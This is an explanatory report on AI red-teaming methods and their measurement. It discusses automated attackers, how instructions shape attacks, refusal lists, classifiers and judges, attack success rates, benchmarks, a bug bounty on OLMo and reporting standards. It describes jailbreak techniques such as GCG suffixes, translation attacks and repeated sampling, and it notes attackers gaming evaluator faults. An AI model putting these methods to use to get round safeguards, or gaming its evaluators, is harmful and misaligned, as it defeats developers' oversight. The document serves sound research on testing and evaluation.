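### What developers and testers use

OpenAI has since built a much larger system. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that the company used while training GPT-5.6. It mainly looks for prompt injections, but it also attempts jailbreaks on subjects such as self-harm and biological weapons. The listed subjects don't include insults or hate speech, so the results are only indirect evidence about offensive replies.

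GPT-Red's training discourages repetition because the attacker and the models it attacks, called defenders, train at the same time. Once a defender learns to resist a trick, the trick stops earning a reward and the attacker has to find another. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker still often settled on a narrow group of tricks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses gave it an incentive to examine each one. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

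Wallace and colleagues also don't count a jailbreak if the prompt already contains the forbidden material and merely asks for a translation or similar change, or if it doesn't resemble a plausible conversation with a user. Testers looking for offensive replies could use the same rule to exclude cases where a chatbot repeats a slur because someone asked it to.

Many professional testers have been slower to adopt such tools. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports widespread distrust of automated tools among the 15 red-teamers interviewed. Eleven had high hopes for the tools but did not rely on the ones available. The interviews predate GPT-Red, and 15 people can't represent the whole field, but OpenAI's practice is clearly not typical of all testers.

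### How the instructions change the result

Even a fully automated test begins with instructions a person wrote. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much those instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions differed in 13 respects, including length, the range of harms covered, whether they gave examples and how they defined harm. Some were only to make the AI behave badly, while others specified a particular risk and its subcategories.

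The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises with human testers, including the Facebook, Anthropic and KAIST studies. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets in total. The broadest version named only the kind of harm, the middle version named a subtype, and the narrowest added a specific example.

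The model GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks from each set and revised them using an existing automated method. Feffer and colleagues tried the attacks on five openly available models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, 20,812 of which gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply on a ten-point scale, and the researchers counted 6 or more as a success. The table gives the success rates by level of detail.

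| Instructions | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Middle | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Narrow | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |

Overall, broad instructions worked best and moderately specific ones worst. Narrow instructions did better than moderately specific ones only because of attacks about psychological harm, the closest of the three types of harm to offensive replies. For the other two types, success fell steadily as instructions became more specific. The largest target, GLM-5.2, gave harmful replies to 13.9 per cent of attacks written from broad instructions about physical harm, but only 5.3 per cent of those written from narrow ones. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals.

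Instruction length showed a similar pattern. Attacks succeeded 18.0 per cent of the time with short instructions, 14.9 per cent with medium ones and 19.2 per cent with long ones, although short instructions did better than long ones once the researchers adjusted for other differences. They suggest that medium instructions restrict the attacker without giving it enough help, but the experiment did not test this.

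Instructions that included examples had a success rate of 21.7 per cent, against 14.4 per cent for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a lower rate than those that didn't, 15.1 per cent against 18.7. These results are weaker evidence than those on specificity, which the researchers varied deliberately. Whether a set of instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts it came from, and those texts also differed in other ways.

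The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with a leading commercial model, first as attacker and then as target. But length, specificity, examples and definitions together explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in success. Adding the target, the kind of harm and the original text raised this to about 10 per cent. A difference of seven points could still easily reverse the ranking of two chatbots if their testers had used different instructions, though Feffer and colleagues go too far in calling success rates "uninterpretable" without the instructions used to obtain them.

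A larger limitation is that all five original texts were written for human testers, but only models followed them. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions may have lowered success by triggering refusals. A human tester wouldn't refuse in that way and might use a definition to aim attacks better. A person may also get bored, ignore half of a long text or copy the examples too closely. Feffer and colleagues present their simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not a substitute for them.

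### How automated testing compares with human testing

Large numbers of questions are cheaper to generate automatically than to get from human testers. At Anthropic's usual rates for testers, half a million conversations would have cost at least $750,000. This overstates the saving, because a conversation takes more work than one question, but the conclusion still holds. The model that writes the questions doesn't have to be large. Perez and colleagues also tried a version of Gopher with 7 billion parameters, and its zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 4.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than those of the full model. Training a strong attacker can still take a lot of computing power. GPT-Red's training used about as much as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent production models.

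*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also says that automation improves coverage and consistency. The evidence on coverage is mixed. In Perez and colleagues' test, 37 of the 100 phrases that most often marked an offensive reply never appeared in the Facebook conversations, so the automated system found faults that the crowdworkers had missed. The kinds of question also differed, with about 36 per cent of the crowdworkers' opening questions being offensive, compared with at most 19.5 per cent for any of the main automated methods.

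Human testers can also leave large gaps. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), teachers who built their own chatbots tested 91 per cent of the kinds of intended use that later came up, but only 26 per cent of the hostile kinds. The teachers weren't trained testers, and many had told their chatbots not to give pupils direct answers but never tried to break that rule. If somebody had thought to ask for it, an automated system could have tried thousands of ways round the rule.

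It is hard to say whether people or automated systems are better at provoking offensive replies. In Perez and colleagues' study, questions generated by reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty slightly outperformed the crowdworkers' questions and were about as varied. However, the crowdworkers had written their questions for other chatbots, and the comparison used only their opening messages, not the later ones that worked best.

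Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt injection contest. OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it could not practise on the target. GPT-Red, which could practise on the target, did much better. The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also urges care with such contests, because novices lower the average human score and an automated system may make orders of magnitude more attempts, which makes the success rate per attempt a poor basis for comparison. The number of distinct faults found in a day would be more informative.

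Kim and colleagues cite research in which human teams were better than automated systems at finding stereotypes that depend on context or culture. A language model could write a scene like the one their private tutor set up, but something would have to prompt it to. Perez and colleagues did, however, have Gopher generate 10,000 names of groups to ask about, including "Gnomes" and people who like brunch. Such a list might turn up a group that the developers had overlooked.

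The evaluator is the most serious weakness of automated testing, because its mistakes affect the search as well as the final count. If it scores a contemptuous but polite remark about regional graduates as harmless, the question writer gets no reward for drawing it out and learns to try other questions. If it wrongly flags harmless replies, the question writer learns to produce more of them. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can earn its reward by exploiting the evaluator's faults instead of the target's. A human tester can notice a problem in a reply that no classifier would flag.

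At the furniture shop, it would make sense to have a person find the first insult and a model then write several thousand variations on the conversation. These would show how often the insult occurs and which subjects trigger it. Someone should then read a sample of the replies the evaluator passed as well as those it flagged, since any insult it missed will be among the replies it passed.

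## How is it decided that a reply was harmful?

Refusal lists, safety classifiers, language-model judges, and people often differ on whether a reply is harmful, partly because of mistakes and partly because they check for different things.

### What each kind of evaluator checks

The simplest evaluator is a program that searches each reply for phrases chatbots use when they decline, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. The absence of these phrases shows only that the chatbot didn't decline in one of the expected ways. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 37 phrases that includes "never" and "is not". With that list, the program would count the insult "You never stop whining" as a refusal because it contains "never". It would also count a harmless reply such as "Your sofa will arrive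 on Tuesday" as a successful attack, because the reply contains none of the phrases.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 forbidden requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic and two other languages and put them to three small open models. The attack's measured success rate was 96.0 per cent with a refusal list as the evaluator, but 2.7 per cent with a language-model judge that looked for a specific and convincing answer. The researchers reviewed 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

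A safety classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to recognise categories such as hate or violence. It measures how closely a reply resembles text that people labelled harmful. Its score is often a probability, which is easy to misread. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) points out that scores from Google's Perspective API, a popular tool for detecting toxic comments, represent the likelihood of toxicity, not its severity. A mild swear word can therefore score higher than a subtle but vicious remark.

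A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the reply, instructions for scoring it and usually the original request. The instructions determine what it checks. Under one prompt that Wan and colleagues tested, the judge has only to rate harm from 1 to 5. Under another, it must say yes only if the reply is an unambiguous example of the forbidden behaviour, and no if the reply merely discusses it.

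The way a reply is written can also sway a judge's verdict. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested how apologies, citations and length affect judges' safety verdicts. According to a summary in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an apology at the start of a reply could by itself shift a judge's preferences by up to 98 per cent. A judge might therefore rate an insult to a customer as less harmful if the chatbot apologised first.

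People can recognise sarcasm and local insults that software misses, but their judgments depend on what they know. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work but may accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country. People also disagree about what is offensive, so a human judgment is only a reference point.

### Doing what was asked and doing harm

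Wan and colleagues distinguish instruction compliance, which is whether the model did what the request asked, from harmful consequence, which is whether the result could hurt anyone. Evaluators tend to mix the two.

In one example, a model agreed to give bomb-making instructions but then supplied a recipe for sauce. A check against a list of refusal phrases would count this as a successful attack if the reply contained none of them, although the model had neither complied nor done any harm. In another example, a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. It had complied in a sense, but nobody would believe the story. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while two other evaluators treated it as parody.

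In their human marking, Wan and colleagues varied the standard with the severity of the request. For requests about weapons, hacking or serious violence, a reply counted as harmful if it offered steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For requests about fake news, defamation or insults, a reply counted only if it could plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes were excluded. This is a sensible compromise, since markers shouldn't have to test whether weapon instructions work, but a single success rate then combines two standards.

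Checking whether the chatbot did as it was told is a poor test for many offensive replies. The tester at the furniture shop never asked for an insult, so an evaluator can't judge the insult by compliance. A comic roast written on request complies fully and may hurt nobody. In both cases, it is more useful to ask whether the reply causes harm, though this is harder to judge from the text alone because harm depends on who reads the reply.

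### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually test an automated evaluator by comparing its verdicts with a person's. Suppose that a person and a classifier each mark the same 200 replies from the shop's chatbot, with these invented results:

| | Person: offensive | Person: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: offensive | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Classifier: harmless | 8 | 172 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

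They agree on 184 replies, or 92 per cent. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because most of the replies are harmless. If both had labelled replies at random, each calling 10 per cent offensive, they would have agreed on "offensive" 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and on "harmless" 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), for a total of 82 per cent.

Cohen's kappa, a two-rater counterpart of the measure that Ganguli and colleagues used, shows how much of the remaining room for agreement the pair actually achieved:

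κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

Many researchers report only raw agreement. Hu and colleagues, for example, found that the judge in their Singapore study agreed with people on 93.25 per cent of 400 items. How good that is depends on how many of the 400 were hateful.

A low kappa between software and people can come from disagreement among the people rather than a fault in the software. For *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), three games researchers marked 100 messages from the streaming site Twitch. The average kappa was 0.55 between two researchers and 0.53 between a researcher and a language model. No evaluator could agree closely with all three researchers when they often disagreed with each other.

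### Eight evaluators mark the same replies

Wan and colleagues searched six major publication venues in June 2025 and reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models to see how researchers define harm. Only five papers developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, and 18 let the evaluating model decide what was harmful. Some papers used more than one approach. Yet 66 of the 76 reported an attack success rate. Readers of many of these papers would have to inspect a borrowed classifier or prompt to learn what counted as a success.

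The researchers then compared eight evaluators on identical replies. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely reused collection, and put them to two open models from Meta, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their first attack, GCG, uses an automated search to find a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes a model more likely to comply. This attack produced 1,040 replies. The first author marked all of them without seeing the other verdicts and counted 48 successful attacks.

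The table's first two columns of figures show each model's success rate. The last two show how many harmful replies each evaluator missed and how many harmless ones it flagged, taking the human verdict as correct.

| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Kappa | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
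| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| Judge, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| Judge, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| Judge, 0–10 scale, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| Judge, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

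The rates range from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, although every evaluator judged the same replies. All eight agreed that 10 replies were harmful and 918 were not. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the annotator considered harmful.

OpenAI Moderation, a tool for screening text, agreed with the annotator on 960 of the 1,040 replies. That is 92 per cent, the same as the invented classifier above, but its kappa was only 0.21 because harmful replies were rarer here. A program that called every reply harmless would have agreed on 992, or 95 per cent, and had a kappa of 0. The tool may perform better on other tasks. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports 0.81 "consistency" between the tool and people, although that figure may not be a kappa.

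HarmBench's classifier and OpenAI's tool also ranked the models in opposite order. The classifier made Llama 3 look safer and the tool made it look more dangerous, while the annotator found little difference between the models. The classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful replies, 14 of which answered requests for misinformation such as fake reviews. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged 34 Llama 3 replies, 32 of which contained a refusal phrase. Most of those responded to requests about bombs or weapons. The tool is given only the reply, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can look violent.

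Flagging a refusal as harmful is a mistake under any sensible definition of harm. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, so its failure to flag fake news may not be a mistake. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made, the gap between the models was statistically significant on OpenAI's tool but not on HarmBench's classifier.

Larger differences remained when the evaluator changed. A second attack altered the models internally to suppress refusals, and every evaluator gave it a higher success rate than GCG, by 58.1 to 91.0 percentage points. The choice of evaluator therefore matters most when the systems or attacks being compared perform similarly, as rival chatbots often do.

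The study has several limits. A single annotator supplied the human verdicts, using a rule written after a trial round, so kappa measures closeness to one person's view of harm. The requests were all in English and came from one collection. Both models are old, as is GPT-4o, which all four judges used. The judges' prompts differed in several ways, so the study can't show that stating the criteria caused the better agreement. Most of the successful replies gave harmful instructions in calm language, so the exact figures may not apply to abuse. But the evaluators gave different verdicts on identical replies, so the finding that they disagree doesn't depend on the annotator being right.

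### Moving the cutoff

An evaluator that gives a score needs a cutoff, the lowest score that counts as harmful. Suppose that a judge scores 1,000 replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), as in this invented case:

| Score | Replies | Success rate if the cutoff is here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 880 | – |
| 2 | 60 | 12.0% |
| 3 | 35 | 6.0% |
| 4 | 17 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.8% |

A company could report a success rate of 6 per cent or 0.8 per cent from the same scores, depending on the cutoff it chose. When Wan and colleagues used a cutoff of 3 with their 1–5 judge, the success rate was 4.6 per cent. When they counted only the top score, as some published studies do, it fell to 1.3 per cent, and kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.31. The cutoff made little difference with their 0–10 judge, whose scores were mostly near 0 or 10.

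The right cutoff depends on what the middle scores mean. On the scale people used for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 3 meant partial compliance with significant caveats, and the researchers counted it as harmful. That is reasonable for requests about weapons, where even a partial answer may help an attacker. It is less clear for offensive replies, because a caveat may show that a slur is being quoted or may do nothing to soften it.

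### When offensive replies are rare

Even an accurate evaluator produces mostly false alarms if offensive replies are rare enough. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are offensive, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 198 replies. Only 31 per cent of the 288 flagged replies are offensive. The apparent rate of offensive replies is 2.9 per cent, nearly three times the true rate of 1 per cent.

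If 2,000 of the 10,000 replies had been offensive, the same classifier would have caught 1,800 and wrongly flagged 160, so 92 per cent of its flags would have been correct. An evaluator can therefore do well on a test set with many offensive replies but badly on a real product. This problem appears in Wan and colleagues' results, where the annotator judged only 13 of the 58 replies flagged by OpenAI's tool to be harmful.

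An evaluator can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about many of the attacks it calls successful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common evaluators on two sets of human-labelled replies. On one set, the judge from the JailbreakBench project was right 85.5 per cent of the time, but more than a third of the attacks it called successful had failed. Most attacks in that set had failed, so an evaluator that called every attack a failure would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

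Evaluators can also miss too many harmful replies. The three-evaluator system behind the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with people on 89.0 per cent of 600 attempts to obtain help with weapons or hacking, but it missed 23.6 per cent of the attempts that succeeded. A developer who relied on it would think the models safer than they were.

False alarms also accumulate when testers repeat a request. Suppose a chatbot never replies offensively to a certain request, but the evaluator wrongly flags 2 per cent of its replies at random. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one flag is 87 per cent (1 − 0.98 to the power of 100), so a tester who counts a single flag as a failure will probably fail the chatbot on that request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes a case in which the attack that appeared most successful relied on this kind of repetition. It became the least successful once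 the researchers allowed for false alarms.

That study found automated evaluators much less reliable than Mu did. People labelled more than 6,000 replies to attacks, and the evaluators agreed with them at a rate close to chance. HarmBench's classifier was right only 45 per cent of the time on one model's replies to direct requests, whereas Mu found it right 88.3 per cent of the time on a different collection.

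Part of the explanation is that people in the coin-flip study marked only replies that another judge had already flagged. This removed the plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to classify. It can't be the whole explanation, because one of Mu's two collections also left out refusals and the better evaluators still did well on it. The attacks differed too, and some of those in the coin-flip study can produce garbled text. An evaluator's accuracy figure applies only to replies like those used to measure it, so testers should have people check a sample of their own chatbot's replies.

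### Can success rates from different studies be compared?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates often can't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They compare the problem to a medical trial in which 65 per cent of patients survive two years on a new drug and 40 per cent survive three years on the old one. These figures don't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

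They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. "Conceptual coherence" requires that the two rates stand for quantities that it makes sense to compare. "Measurement validity" requires that the requests and the evaluator measure those quantities.

Their main example of a failure of coherence is a 2023 study that reported 89 per cent success for a method that varies a model's settings and 31 per cent for GCG. The researchers generated 392 replies to each request with the first method and kept the one that seemed most harmful, but generated only one with GCG. A request that works only 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The higher figure may therefore reflect the number of attempts more than the method.

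Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 requests without any jailbreak, up to 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies highly random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88 per cent with about the same number of attempts, and many of the others scored below 60. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should first show that it works better than repeating the request without one.

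Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the number of attempts for two attacks. The first attack originally led the second by 64 per cent to 32, but after the change it trailed by 16 per cent to 66. The researchers also changed how the first attack searched for prompts, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

Harmless test requests can make results less valid. In the study of 17 jailbreaks, one supposedly forbidden request under "Adult Content" asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it politely breaks no reasonable rule. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests in the "Political Activities" category. A high success rate in these categories mostly shows that the chatbot answers ordinary questions.

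Evaluators cause trouble when they make different mistakes on different chatbots. If α is the true share of harmful replies, c the share of those that the evaluator catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the expected success rate is:

cα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two chatbots that both give harmful replies half the time, and a judge that classifies 80 per cent of each chatbot's replies correctly. The measured rates of harmful replies could still be 60 and 46 per cent if the judge catches 90 per cent of the first chatbot's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30 per cent of its harmless ones, but catches 76 per cent and wrongly flags 16 per cent for the second. Wan and colleagues' results show such gaps in practice. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of 26 harmful replies from Llama 3 but only 5 of 22 from Llama 2.

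A discovered failure is still real despite these problems. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming is valuable for finding examples of bad behaviour, but criticise people who use the numbers to rank systems or attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls their diagnosis qualitative because it doesn't measure the gap in the evidence or show when more data would close it.

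### One test for everybody

One way to make results comparable again is to give every chatbot the same test and the same evaluators. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, produced for a consortium of companies and researchers, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) chose 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories that include hate and sexual content. They sent each request to eight open models, first unchanged and then altered by known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. Because the requests and evaluators stayed the same, the researchers could measure how much each model worsened under attack.

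A shared test needs a shared definition of harm, but Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Their definition scores a reply from 0 to 2 on "legitimization", how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and on "enablement", how much practical help it gives. Each category has its own rules for turning the scores into a verdict. Separate scores are better than a single harm score because they show whether two raters disagree about how accepting the reply is or how useful it is. The definition still applies one answer to questions that companies settle differently, such as whether a chatbot may write erotica for adults, so a chatbot could score worse for following its maker's rules.

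Standardisation also does not remove the evaluator's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues anticipate the proposal and argue that comparisons can mislead even if everything is standardised, because a judge may make different errors on different models. Maple and colleagues report that their own judges tended to flag safe replies as unsafe. Three of the eight models also appeared safer under attack than without it, and the researchers list evaluator error among the possible reasons. Chouldechova and colleagues have the better argument here. A fixed benchmark ensures that everyone attempts the same task, but readers also need the evaluator's error rates for each model before they can trust a small difference in scores.

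A benchmark also covers only what its designers put in it. The MLCommons test uses single requests rather than conversations, and it has no category for ordinary rudeness. A furniture shop's chatbot could get a perfect score and still insult a customer.

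## What must a report show, and where can it be sent?

A useful report shows that a product breaks a rule its maker has stated, explains why the problem matters, and gives enough evidence for a stranger to check the claim. Judges applied roughly these tests at the August 2024 DEF CON bug bounty, where 495 people looked for flaws in the open language model OLMo. McGregor and colleagues, who helped judge the reports, write that hackers who were used to reporting security holes had to learn a different kind of argument.

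### Two days in Las Vegas

The event's organisers deliberately wrote documentation that no model could live up to. According to its model card, a document describing a model's purpose and performance, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, while the WildGuard filter blocked harmful ones. Participants could win money by showing that the model's behaviour contradicted the card badly enough to justify changing it.

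The panel judged each report on significance (is this important?), evidence (does the data support it?) and consistency (does the behaviour violate the documentation?). Participants had little other guidance at the start.

Over two days they filed 200 reports. A full review of each would have been like a small peer review, so the panel began with quick checks and sent most reports back at that stage. The most common reason was that a report offered a single, familiar failure as proof. In ordinary security work, one successful break-in proves that a hole exists. But any language model will sometimes give a bad answer, so the OLMo panel wanted evidence that the model failed on a whole class of requests.

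The event's software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants could not hide failed attempts. The records helped when spot checks showed that some people's arguments did not match their own data. Participants could not label each reply as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgements in free text. McGregor and colleagues think adding such labels would improve the process more than any other single change. The automated scoring tools confused participants more than they helped.

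Some cases remained unclear even with good records. The panel sometimes had to guess why a user wanted the information, and some depictions of religious figures are taboo in one culture but celebrated in another. Reporters can reduce this guesswork by explaining who would be harmed and where.

During the first day, the panel began offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Jailbreaks were easy to mass-produce at $50 each, and the panel received a flood of them. Anthropic's testers had responded to payment per task in much the same way. At the end of that day, the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks, so anyone who relied on them had to demonstrate a more general failure and aim for $500.

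### The engineer and the policy researcher

One participant, a security engineer, began by submitting single-prompt jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The $50 payments encouraged him, but the change at the end of the day frustrated him again. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to show that whole groups of requests got past WildGuard. He won two $500 payments and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. In total he earned $2,350, nearly a third of the $7,400 the organisers paid out.

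McGregor and colleagues believe that he would have given up without the small payments and would not have won the large ones without the stricter rule. This is plausible, but they draw the lesson largely from one person's experience.

The other participant they describe, a policy researcher, reasoned from the documentation that if OLMo supported all common uses, it presumably supported legal advice. The researcher asked for some and OLMo readily gave it, sometimes with mistakes and invented material. The Allen Institute had ruled out this use in a separate document that participants had not received, and the panel then added the exclusion to the model card.

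The policy researcher's method suits testing for offensive replies because it needs no trickery and tests what an ordinary user might do. At the furniture shop, a tester could start with a promise of courteous service and check whether the chatbot replies courteously to customers who complain, joke or write poor English.

McGregor and colleagues say the new wording makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of the lawyers who filed invented case law. That seems optimistic, because the panel changed the card but not the model, and a lawyer who never read the card could still ask for advice and get it. Their stronger suggestion, made elsewhere, is that a developer who can't judge reports about a particular use should prohibit that use and train the model to refuse it. They also discuss listing the permitted uses and treating everything else as unsupported. A furniture shop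 could easily write such a list, but the maker of a general-purpose model would struggle to.

### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot of an insult doesn't show the system prompt, the number of attempts, or, usually, the whole conversation. Anyone can also edit the text of a web page before taking the screenshot.

Suppose the shop's chatbot insults customers in 0.5 per cent of conversations. A tester who holds 200 conversations has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one insult (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). If the rate were 5 per cent, she would almost certainly see one. She could take the same screenshot in either case, although the second chatbot insults customers ten times as often.

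The same thing happens when many people make one attempt each. If 500 people each try a chatbot that gives an insult 0.5 per cent of the time, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of them gets an insult. That person is also the most likely to post the result, because polite answers attract little interest.

Pictures also cause trouble for companies that use language models to sort incoming reports. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could tell 8,542 valid reports from 1,400 invalid ones, all publicly disclosed on HackerOne, a platform where companies run bug bounties. The models misjudged some reports that relied on screenshots or video and had too little text to assess. The reports were about ordinary software bugs, and a human reviewer can look at a picture.

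### Twelve insults in 200 conversations

Suppose a more careful tester decides beforehand to hold 200 separate conversations. She sends the same messages with the same settings in each and records every result. The chatbot insults her in 12 conversations, a rate of 6 per cent.

The true rate may be higher or lower, because another 200 conversations would probably give a slightly different count. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96, Wilson's method gives the two ends of the interval as:

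[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.2 per cent. The table compares this with two other possible results.

| Insults in 200 conversations | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 12 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |

The company can't reasonably dismiss 12 insults in 200 conversations as bad luck. If the true rate were 0.5 per cent, fewer than one in a billion such tests would produce 12 or more. After only one insult, the true rate could still be trivial or fairly serious, and even 200 polite replies don't rule out a rate of 1 per cent.

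The interval accounts only for chance, so the tester still has to guard against other errors. If an automated evaluator did the counting, some of the 12 may be false alarms, so someone should read them all and attach them in full. She also has to run all 200 conversations, because stopping as soon as the count looks impressive tends to overstate the rate.

She also learns little about other conversations by repeating one. Suppose she instead writes ten conversations and repeats each 20 times. If all 12 insults come from the conversation about a late sofa, the rate is 60 per cent for that conversation and zero for the other nine. An engineer would learn much more from these separate rates than from the average of 6 per cent. The interval above would no longer apply, because it requires every trial to have the same chance of an insult.

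To show that the failure is systematic, the tester needs to repeat the insult enough to rule out a fluke and vary the conversation to find what triggers it. The simplest way to find the trigger is to change one thing at a time, such as the product, the complaint, or the amount of teasing. If the service lets her resend a saved conversation, including the chatbot's earlier jokes, she can also regenerate only the last reply and keep everything before it the same.

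### What a rare failure can still prove

One genuine offensive or policy-violating reply is enough to disprove a claim that the chatbot never produces them. For some failures, one reply is also enough to justify action. If a children's chatbot encourages a child to hurt himself, the company should investigate before anyone has measured how often this happens.

A rare failure can affect many people if the chatbot is used heavily enough, but the tester can't estimate how many without evidence of the failure rate. She can't determine that rate from a single reply, or whether a rival's chatbot is safer. Bounty rules may also require a failure to recur before it qualifies for payment.

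A tester who gets one bad reply and has no time to try to reproduce it should report it as a lead and state how many attempts she made. One bad reply in three tries is weak evidence, but a company can use it. If 40 people independently report the same problem, the company has a good reason to run its own test.

### What to put in the report

The table lists what an engineer would need in order to check the invented furniture-shop case.

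| What to include | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact product and version | Chat window on the shop's website, with date and times; underlying model unknown |
| Settings | Default settings, English, signed out, used from Britain |
| Full transcript | All 200 conversations as text, with the 12 insults marked |
| Number of trials | 200, chosen beforehand, each in a new conversation |
| Rule violated | The shop's published promise of courteous service |
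| People who could be harmed | Customers who joke with the chatbot about late orders |
| Method of judging harm | Two people marked every final reply separately and disagreed on three |

Version and settings matter because the public can use one model in several forms. Longpre and colleagues, who surveyed existing reporting forms, give the example of Claude, which is available through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, version and route of access, and also the location, because laws differ between countries. Most forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

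The tester should separate what she observed from what she suspects. An outsider can see that the chatbot insulted her after ten jokes, but usually can't know whether the cause was the training data, the system prompt or a filter. For this reason, academic researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues objected to a draft form that asked reporters to identify the cause. They also wanted reporters to rate harm to individuals separately from harm to society, because some faults look minor in one reply but become serious at scale.

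Complete records have become more valuable as companies receive more reports written by AI. Zheng and colleagues describe submissions that look convincing but contain invented evidence, and cite Daniel Stenberg, founder of the software project curl, who complained publicly about the time they waste. Language models cannot yet reliably catch invalid reports. In the HackerOne test, GPT-5 classified 82 per cent of reports correctly but recognised only about 28 per cent of the invalid ones. Accepting every report would have been correct about 86 per cent of the time. Giving GPT-5 similar past reports, with reviewers' reasons for rejecting the invalid ones, raised the share of invalid reports it recognised from 29 to 86 per cent, but Zheng and colleagues tried this on only one type of bug.

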